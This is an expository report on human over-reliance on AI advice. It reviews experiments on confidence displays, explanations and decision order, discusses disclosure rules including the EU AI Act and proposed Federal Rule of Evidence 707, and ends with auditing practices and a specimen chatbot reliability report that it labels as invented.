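People can learn to correct for a miscalibrated system if they quickly find out whether its advice was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people brief animations of coloured dots. Participants saw an AI system's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue. Participants got feedback after each of 50 trials.

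| Confidence figures | Accuracy in the first 10 trials | Accuracy in the last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, with higher figures for wrong answers | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model. If $p$ is the confidence on the screen and $v$ is the chance that the participant believes the AI is right, then

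$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $b$ is the participant's general trust in the AI and $w$ is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the gap between $v$ and the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong). At the start, a typical participant treated a stated 50% as about 65%. Someone with an overconfident system can mostly correct for it by lowering $b$. Someone who sees reversed confidence figures must unlearn the idea that higher confidence is better and make $w$ negative. In the group with reversed figures, 44% of participants failed to learn, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

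Few people have such good conditions for learning outside a laboratory. The confidence figures in the experiment were so informative that an ideal user could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so participants saw about 25 errors in 50 trials, whereas a tool that is wrong 2% of the time would make about one. Feedback also came sooner than it often does at work, where a lawyer may wait months for a court's ruling and an analyst may never get any feedback.

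### When displayed confidence makes little difference

These experiments on confidence show that accurate signals are better than misleading ones, but they had no group that saw the same advice without a confidence signal. Cohen and colleagues made that comparison and found no clear benefit. On questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, people were right 47.0% of the time when they saw the AI's probability for each possible answer, and 48.5% when they saw only its chosen answer. On visual puzzles, people who saw the probabilities were the most accurate (60.5%), but the differences between the groups with AI help were not statistically significant. With only 20 people in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a modest benefit.

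The probabilities for the visual puzzles did contain useful information. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5%, or 9 points higher, if the software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart and otherwise kept the person's answer. They worked out this rule after the experiment, so the calculation probably overstates the gain, but it suggests that people did not make full use of the probabilities.

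Telling people the AI's overall accuracy did not make them defer to it much either. In another of their experiments, participants read on screen that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% after seeing its answer. Accepting every answer would presumably have raised their accuracy much further. The more confident they were in their own answer, the less likely they were to switch.

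Confidence figures can also fail when users most need them. In the trivia tournaments that *AI, Take the Wheel* describes, the AI's confidence was almost useless for deciding who was right when it disagreed with the human team. A developer that measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones across all questions could miss this problem, because people and the AI agree on many of them. Auditors should therefore also calculate AUROC for the disagreements alone.

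More detail about uncertainty is not always better. In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 health professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic advice with no information about uncertainty, a moderate amount or a large amount. They concluded that a moderate amount best supports appropriate reliance. That conclusion is only suggestive because it rests on a statistical analysis of why participants relied on the advice.

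### Words, colours, ranges and disclaimers

A percentage is precise, but people interpret it differently. Fregosi and colleagues used words partly because one earlier study had treated 75% as high confidence and another had treated it as medium. People also interpret words differently. For example, one reader may take "moderately confident" to mean 55% and another 80%. A developer could show the percentage beside the word.

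Verbal hedges can make people more careful. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…" to a model's answers reduced over-reliance. But hedges improve decisions only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. If a chatbot hedges every answer, users can only become more sceptical of all of them, and they may reject good advice along with the bad.

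Colours are quick to read but leave out detail. If ChatGPT's test accuracy were 85%, the light in Qazi and colleagues' trial would be orange for average ratings of both 86% and 99%. The boundary for red depends on ChatGPT's past accuracy, not on how much harm a mistake would do. In the earlier example of the missed emergency, where advice to stay at home had to be right at least 98% of the time, an orange light at 90% would be far too reassuring.

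Ranges suit estimates of quantities, such as the value of a legal claim. Unlike a single figure of £40,000, a range of £20,000 to £60,000 shows a client how much the result could vary. But the ranges have to contain the true value as often as the developer claims, and the client has to understand that the true value may fall outside the range.

A disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" describes a system's answers in general, without stating how accurate they are. Because it appears on every answer, it cannot help users choose which ones to check. It is unclear whether ranges or disclaimers improve decisions about advice from chatbots, so developers should not count a disclaimer as a safeguard until they have tested its effect on users' decisions with both right and wrong answers.

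### Explanations

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to judge whether moles were cancerous. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right on ten of them. Everyone saw the AI's prediction, and some groups also saw a heat map of the important parts of the image, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows how much the AI changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

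| Shown with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations gave the best average result, a gain of 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the confidence figure alone, because the AI was usually right. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had responded in the same way, written explanations would have given the worst result. The language model was explaining a separate program's predictions, so it produced plausible arguments for wrong predictions as well as right ones. Participants tended to trust its explanations even when dermatologists had rated them poor.

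Accuracy rose by an average of 6.1 points across all the groups, but most of this gain came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. Half of the images showed cancers, so accuracy on those, where mistakes matter most, can have risen by only about 1 point.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong advice had little effect on their accuracy. The researchers attribute this to medical expertise, but the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. The comparison with medical students on the same task is better evidence that expertise helps, since the students followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong.

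In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that the physicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. Their gain was about 8 points larger than with written explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is too early to conclude that hospitals should remove explanations.

Cohen and colleagues found that written explanations helped people answer the LSAT questions. People who saw them were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. They also corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5%, and were the only group to do better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. On the visual puzzles, people with written explanations corrected just 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group with AI help, although the differences were not statistically significant.

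A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. A member of the public who reads that a mole has an irregular border may not know how irregular a border must be to cause concern. An explanation that people cannot check may only make them more confident, as happened when Cohen and colleagues showed explanations after the AI's answer. The extra detail in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues did not help people tell right advice from wrong either.

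### Cited evidence

People value evidence when it is easy to reach. Warren and colleagues had 208 online workers decide whether to accept an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or ask for more research. Participants could open two source documents on the same screen. They named these documents as the most useful information, regardless of whether the AI was right or how certain it was, but used them less when they also had a written explanation. These self-reports do not show that reading the evidence made participants' decisions more accurate.

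Links to other pages get less attention. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. Listing sources still reduced over-reliance in that study, perhaps because people recognised reputable names. But its researchers had chosen accurate, high-quality sources, which a chatbot may not do.

Checking citations can help users identify which answers to doubt. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. The AI's answer was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought at least one citation supported it, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. These figures imply that about 13 of the 24 wrong answers were among the 38 judged to lack a supporting citation, so a physician who investigated only those 38 would have examined more than half of the errors.

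The other 11 errors are more dangerous because a citation seemed to support them. Physicians gave up their own correct answers most often in these cases. A developer could reduce the risk by showing the exact cited passage beside each claim, and by separately checking for sources that discuss the right subject but do not establish the claim. That check would need the same testing as the confidence figures.

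### Making people decide first

Seeing advice first can anchor a person's judgment. In *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment on AI summaries of user reviews, negative summaries shown before the reviews influenced people most. Summaries shown after the reviews often did not change people's opinions. Choosing a product is very different from choosing a treatment, but the result fits the worry that early advice affects how people interpret what they read next.

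The medical evidence for making people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's is weaker than some accounts suggest. Xu and colleagues found that the order made no significant difference to final accuracy for physicians or the public. As Columbia DBMI reports, people did defer more when they saw the AI's suggestion first. The study counted people as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Among the public, the share who met this definition rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant after adjustment. Each person also saw only two wrong predictions, so someone who would have misjudged both images without help could count as deferential.

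In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if clinicians see an AI's assessment before or after giving their own. The trial used 70 clinicians and a specially prompted version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's assessment first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% with conventional resources. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. On final diagnoses and next steps, however, those who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

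Everett and colleagues did not plant errors, and the AI scored 87% on its own. Having people judge first is meant to protect them from wrong advice, so a test with mostly good advice will show more of its drawbacks than its benefits. People may, for example, cling to their first answer. In the trivia tournaments, teams whose wrong first answer matched one of their two AI teammates' suggestions failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

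Clinicians who committed first also spent an average of 57 seconds longer on each case, though this difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions, the difference rose to 92 seconds and became significant. For a clinician with 20 cases a day, these differences would add 19 to 31 minutes.

The earlier condition for checking also applies to deciding first. Suppose a tool is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. If deciding first helps users catch an extra 20% of the 50 errors, they correct 10 more. If it also makes them override an extra 2% of the right advice, they introduce 19 new errors. Deciding first is then worthwhile only if the benefit of correcting an error is more than 1.9 times the harm of introducing one, before counting the extra time. That may be true for a possible heart attack but not for a mild rash.

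The clinician's answer can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases to see how often the AI's supposedly independent assessment included all three of the clinician's first diagnoses. It did so in 48% of cases when the clinician had gone first, but in only 3% when the AI had. Clinicians could easily take such agreement as confirmation. A system that asks for the user's view first should therefore record it but withhold it from the model until the model has given its own.

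### What to show each kind of user

For clinicians, the best-supported option is to show the AI's general accuracy along with a warning about the particular answer, because Qazi and colleagues compared the same advice with and without that combination. However, this was a single trial with planted errors, and its results are consistent with a wide range of benefits. Hospitals could require clinicians to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice only when a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse.

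A lawyer probably needs the relevant passage beside each claim, with an explanation that connects the two. Explanations seem to help most when people can check the argument, and lawyers can do this by reading the judgment. But the evidence for this recommendation comes from studies of law school entrance questions, dermatologists and online fact-checkers. Researchers would need to test it on practising lawyers, using real cases that the AI has misread.

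It makes sense to show a threat analyst the underlying records and ask for an independent judgment before revealing the system's score. Another approach is to have people answer parts of a question without seeing the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found less sign of over-reliance with this than when people saw the AI's two most likely answers. Analysts could also learn what a confidence score means from staged cases with known answers, since they rarely learn the truth about real ones. None of this evidence comes from working analysts, and an independent judgment could take too long in an emergency.

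A lay user needs a plain warning about the particular answer and a clear next step, such as calling a doctor today. Xu told Columbia DBMI that a good health AI should sometimes say "You should not rely heavily on this answer". In his experiment, participants judged photographs of other people's moles. Showing only a confidence figure with the AI's prediction did the least harm when the AI was wrong, but it also helped least when the AI was right. Researchers still need to find out whether a frightened person with chest pain would notice such a warning, understand it and call for help.

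## What do developers have to disclose, and who checks it?

Rules on AI advice tend to require developers to inform professional buyers, or require professionals to check a tool's output. The person who follows the advice often has only the information the developer chooses to publish.

### What users need and what developers publish

Someone who follows advice without checking it needs to know how often that kind of advice is wrong for people like them. For a triage chatbot, the most useful figure is probably how many of the people it tells to stay home need emergency care.

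Developers often publish averages instead of failure rates. A HealthBench score, for example, is a share of rubric points, and nobody can convert it into a rate of dangerous answers. OpenAI reported a 71% fall in flagged factual problems without giving the starting rate. Developers seem to publish even less about how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The last calibration curves for a major model may date from 2023.

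In 2020, Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed a "model facts" label for clinical tools. The label is a single page for clinicians that covers what a tool predicts, how well it did in validation, when to use it and when not to. The format suits a tool with one job, such as predicting sepsis. A chatbot that answers any question would need a separate label for each important use, because its accuracy on rashes doesn't show how accurate it is on chest pain.

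Reporting guidelines do a similar job for research. Under CONSORT-AI, a 2020 guideline for randomised trials of medical AI, researchers should state which version of a system they tested and describe any analysis of its errors. The version matters because a developer can respond to an unwelcome result by pointing out that the product has changed, as OpenAI did after the ChatGPT Health study. But the guideline covers only published trials, so it doesn't apply to a company that never runs one.

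### Who must tell what to whom

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, imposes the most direct duty to disclose accuracy. Under Articles 13 and 15, providers of high-risk systems must state how accurate each system is, and how they measured this, in the instructions for organisations that use it. High-risk uses include emergency patient triage. The Act exempts systems built only for military purposes. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias. The Act's duties take effect at different times for different types of system.

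Article 15 calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number, so the buyer has to judge whether the stated figure is good enough. The instructions also go to the hospital rather than the patient, so a hospital could know that its triage tool misses 3% of emergencies while its patients see only the advice.

American law relies more on professionals to check the advice themselves. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. But this access does not guarantee a good review. The dermatology physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues could read the passages behind each answer, yet often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

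Lawyers have a duty to check too. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, advises them to verify AI output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Some courts have gone further. According to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, Connecticut's judges now require lawyers and people representing themselves to verify every citation, legal authority and piece of evidence that generative AI produces, and those who don't can lose their case. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that a federal appeals court has also made human review mandatory for all filings that use AI.

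These court rules place the duty on the person who files, who may know little about where a tool goes wrong. If a memo cites 20 cases and each takes 15 minutes to read, checking them all takes five hours. If the vendor disclosed that most of its tool's errors came from questions involving several states, the lawyer would at least know what to check first.

### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

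Courts face a different problem when AI output is itself the evidence. Suppose a prosecutor wants to show a jury a facial recognition match, and the only witness is an officer who ran the search but doesn't know how the software works. If a human expert had made the match, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 would require proof that the expert's methods were reliable. It is unclear whether the rule applies when software made the match.

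Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out the latest draft. (Jesse Furman is the judge who chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the rules of evidence for American federal courts.) The draft applies to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The party offering the output would have to show that, more likely than not, it

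- will help the judge or jury,
- is based on sufficient facts or data,
- comes from reliable principles and methods, and
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

These are the requirements of Rule 702. The committee published a shorter version for comment in August 2025 and revised it in May 2026.

| | August 2025 draft | May 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated evidence", except from simple scientific instruments | Products of artificial intelligence |
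| Is an expert necessary? | Not stated in the rule, though the committee expected the test to be hard to pass without one | Ordinarily yes, but a judge may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | Not stated in the rule | Required |

The committee also listed questions for judges to consider, including whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether the other side can reproduce or audit the output. Papers that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) prepared for its May meeting show why validation in similar circumstances matters. They describe a system that learned to tell huskies from wolves in photographs by looking for snow, which was common in the pictures of only one of the two animals. A test on more pictures of the same kind would have made the system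 look excellent.

If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the evidence. But the judge could admit it if an expert describes how developers trained the system and shows, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. This exception is sensible because a good test measures how often the system is right, and even a wrong answer can come with a persuasive explanation.

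The phrase "low rate of error" could still mislead a court. When real threats are rare, most of an accurate tool's alarms can be false, as in the earlier example of threats to schools. A judge should ask how often the tool's alarms are right in a population like the one in the case.

Some of the tools already described would be hard to defend under the draft's test. For example, GPT-4o coded the same terrorism case differently from run to run when Acklin and colleagues tested it, so a party offering one of those runs as evidence would find it hard to show that the method was reliable.

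### The dispute over the rule

The main argument for Rule 707 is that a party can avoid scrutiny by presenting AI evidence without an expert. The other side cannot cross-examine a program, and the program may have faults that they cannot find. Furman reports that many commenters, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, believe parties are already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

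The committee voted 8–1 to publish Rule 707, and the Justice Department cast the only vote against it, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The department argued that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that Rule 707 addressed a speculative future need. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the department later said the rule "would serve little purpose". The American Bar Association also calls the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

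Rule 702 seems to work when an expert testifies. The committee's papers describe two cases. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight*, an engineer finished his report on a faulty tool and then used ChatGPT to confirm his conclusions. The court allowed his testimony because it rested on his own analysis. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a court excluded an expert's declaration because he had used AI to draft parts of it and missed the citations the AI invented. Both courts in effect asked whether the expert had deferred to the AI.

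The rule is meant to cover AI output offered without an expert, which neither case involved. It is harder to say whether the rule is needed in practice. A witness at the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) hearing in January had found no case in which a party offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. That doesn't contradict the civil liberties groups, because facial recognition and many other forensic programs are not generative AI. The department's objection is therefore stronger for chatbots than for the software that police already use. The department also prosecutes federal crimes, so the rule would make more work for its own lawyers.

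Other critics feared the rule would do harm. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence, and that "machine-generated" covers technologies other than AI. The worry is that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert could look like permission to leave the expert out. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360 reports. Roth's reply is convincing about the law, but a lawyer who had never thought of leaving out the expert might get the idea from the rule.

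Lawyers for Civil Justice, another opponent, wanted the rule to presume that parties need an expert and to set separate standards for machines instead of borrowing those in Rule 702. The revised draft adopts the presumption but keeps the Rule 702 standards. With separate standards, the same output could face one test if an expert presented it and another if no expert did. A drawback of the presumption is that experts are expensive, and a defendant with little money may need to use AI evidence too.

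Of the 59 comments that addressed the rule, three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. In May 2026 the committee decided to have technology experts examine the revised draft in the autumn before putting it out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

The committee met in Boston on 15 October. According to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice, one purpose of the expert session was to decide whether Rule 707 was necessary at all. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, or convincing fabricated recordings, which are the subject of a separate draft rule. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut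 As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. Rule 707 therefore remains a draft that is unlikely to be adopted, and judges must rely on the existing rules.

Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would apply only to evidence at trial. It would not cover a chatbot that advises a tenant or a gun alert that sends police to a school. It could still affect what software police departments buy, because they would have a reason to choose a developer that could supply validation studies.

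### Checking real cases after release

Tests before release cannot cover everything users will ask, so somebody has to check real cases too. One way is to relax the checking in stages. Suppose an AI system prescribes acne treatments from a short list. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, the physician reviews decisions after the system has made them. After that, the physician checks a weekly sample.

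The staged approach limits harm while the evidence is weakest. By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious error would show that the error rate is below about 3%, and 500 would show that it is below about 0.6%. A limit of 0.6% may be low enough for acne creams, but it would be far too high for a drug that could stop someone's heart.

How quickly the weekly sample would reveal a new fault depends on its size. If a share $p$ of prescriptions is wrong and the physician checks $n$ at random, the chance of seeing at least one error is

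$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a week and a software update makes 1% of them wrong. A physician who checks 20 a week has an 18% chance of seeing an error in any given week. It would take five or six weeks on average to see the first, and by then about 55 patients would have received a bad prescription. Checking 100 a week raises the chance to 63% and cuts the average wait to less than two weeks. (These numbers are invented and assume that the physician recognises every error.)

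Physicians who see the AI's decision first may simply agree with it, so for part of the sample they should choose a treatment before they see what the system prescribed. This takes longer but gives a much better estimate of how often the system is wrong.

That estimate is also needed to interpret overrides, the cases in which a professional rejects the advice, because a low override rate can mean either that the tool is good or that its users are inattentive. Suppose clinicians override a tool in 2% of cases and are always right to do so. They are catching every error if the independent sample shows that the tool is wrong in 2% of cases, but missing three errors in five if it is wrong in 5%.

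A useful log records the model version, the advice, the user's final decision and, where possible, what happened to the patient. Joseph Zaki, a lawyer who commented on Rule 707, wanted courts to consider whether a party can identify the version that produced an output and supply records that would reveal any tampering. Hospitals need the same records to tell whether a run of errors began with an update.

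### Retesting after an update

Developers should rerun the same cases whenever they change the model. Comparing only the totals can hide new faults. Suppose the old version was wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and the new one is wrong in 40. The new version might have fixed 30 old errors and introduced 20 new ones. If $f$ is the number of cases fixed and $g$ the number newly wrong, a simple test of whether the change is more than chance is

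$$z = \frac{f-g}{\sqrt{f+g}}$$

Here $z$ is $10/\sqrt{50}$, or about 1.4, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance, so the improvement could easily be luck. The 20 new errors are also worth checking one by one. If several are missed heart attacks and the 30 fixed errors were needless appointments, the update has probably made the tool more dangerous.

### Why tests and real use can disagree

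A 2026 audit of 20,000 mental-health conversations found a lower failure rate in real use than tests had suggested. This is encouraging, but the two rates may not be comparable. The audit's rate may be a share of all conversations, most of which carry little risk, while the test rate is a share of the difficult cases that testers choose.

Suppose 1% of 20,000 conversations involve a risk of suicide, and the chatbot handles 5% of those badly. There are then ten failures among 200 risky conversations. The failure rate across all conversations is 0.05%, but a test made up entirely of risky cases would give a rate of 5% for the same chatbot behavior. An audit should therefore report failures as a share of risky conversations as well as of all conversations.

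Developers should also disclose how the auditors found the failures. If software selects the conversations that clinicians read, failures in the risky conversations it misses will not be counted. Having clinicians read a random sample of the remaining conversations would help, but the sample has to be large if risky ones are rare.

Real conversations contain omissions and misunderstandings that test writers may not think of. Tests include rare emergencies that might not turn up in months of use. A developer needs both, and a low failure rate in ordinary use is not a good reason to dismiss a test failure.

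### Auditors' access and independence

Outsiders can learn a lot by using a product as a customer would. Without help from Westlaw or LexisNexis, Afane and colleagues showed how often the two services' fifty-state surveys were wrong. But a customer cannot usually see how many people followed the wrong answers, or stop the developer from changing the model halfway through a test. To do these things, an auditor needs a fixed version of the model, permission to run thousands of cases, and logs with users' identities removed.

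The May draft of Rule 707 addresses part of this need. Judges would consider whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators had access to it, for example through research licences. Jessie Randazzo, a lawyer who supported the rule, asked the committee to address proprietary systems whose code and training data defendants cannot see. Access to the code would help explain an error, but permission to run many new cases through the system is probably more useful for measuring accuracy.

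An auditor with good access may depend on the developer for both that access and payment. Even honest audits can mislead if the developer decides which ones to publish. Suppose a tool is wrong 5% of the time and a company commissions five audits of 200 cases each. Chance alone will make the results differ, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. On average, the lowest of the five measured error rates will be about 3.2%. If the company publishes only that audit, readers will think the tool is more reliable than it is.

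The simplest protection is to announce each audit before it begins and publish the result whatever it is. Magesh and colleagues registered their questions in advance, whereas Vals AI let vendors withdraw from its study of legal research tools before publication. The auditor should also choose the cases and keep them secret until the test is over, since a developer who has seen them could train the model to answer them. The developer can reasonably ask to correct factual mistakes in the report, but should not be able to block its publication.

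### A specimen report

The report below uses invented numbers for an invented triage chatbot. The auditors tested far more emergencies than the chatbot would encounter in ordinary use, so they converted the results to 10,000 typical users. They assumed that 500 have an emergency, 3,500 need a clinician within two days and 6,000 can safely stay at home. For example, the chatbot told 12 of the 3,000 emergency patients in the test (0.4%) to stay at home, which is equivalent to 2 of the 500.

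| Harbour Triage 4.1 | Reliability report, 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who it is for | Adults with new symptoms who write in English. Nobody has tested it for children or during pregnancy. |
| If it says "stay at home" | Of 10,000 typical users, 4,377 get this advice. About 2 of them have an emergency (95% confidence interval 1 to 4), and 175 need a clinician within two days. |
| If it says "go to emergency care now" | Of 10,000 typical users, 1,190 get this advice, and 485 of them have an emergency. |
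| Emergencies missed | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%, interval 2.4% to 3.7%). It told 78 of these patients to see a clinician within two days and 12 to stay at home. |
| Weakest area | Breathing problems, where it missed 21 of 300 emergencies (7.0%, interval 4.6% to 10.5%). |
| Asking again | The auditors put each emergency to the chatbot three times. It missed 138 of 3,000 (4.6%) at least once. |
| Stated confidence | Across all 7,000 test cases, it was right in 92.5% of the 5,600 answers it marked "confident" and 52% of the 1,400 it marked "unsure". It was "confident" in 4 of the 12 emergencies in which it advised staying at home. |
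| What people did with the advice | In a trial with emergency scenarios, 312 of 400 people who used the chatbot chose emergency care, compared with 256 of 400 who used their usual sources. The chatbot gave 56 people advice that was not urgent enough, and 45 of them followed it. |
| Reference answers | Three clinicians with no ties to the developer judged each case without seeing the chatbot's answer. |
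| Auditor | A university team chose the cases and kept them secret. The developer paid a fixed fee in advance and could not block publication. |
| Checks since release | Clinicians read 200 random conversations a week. In eight weeks they found 80 emergencies, of which the chatbot missed 3. This is too few to show whether it has got better or worse. |
| Updates | These results apply only to version 4.1. The auditors will repeat the test before any new version reaches users. |
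| What to do if it is unsure | Call a nurse or doctor today. If you have trouble breathing or chest pain, call an ambulance, whatever the chatbot says. |
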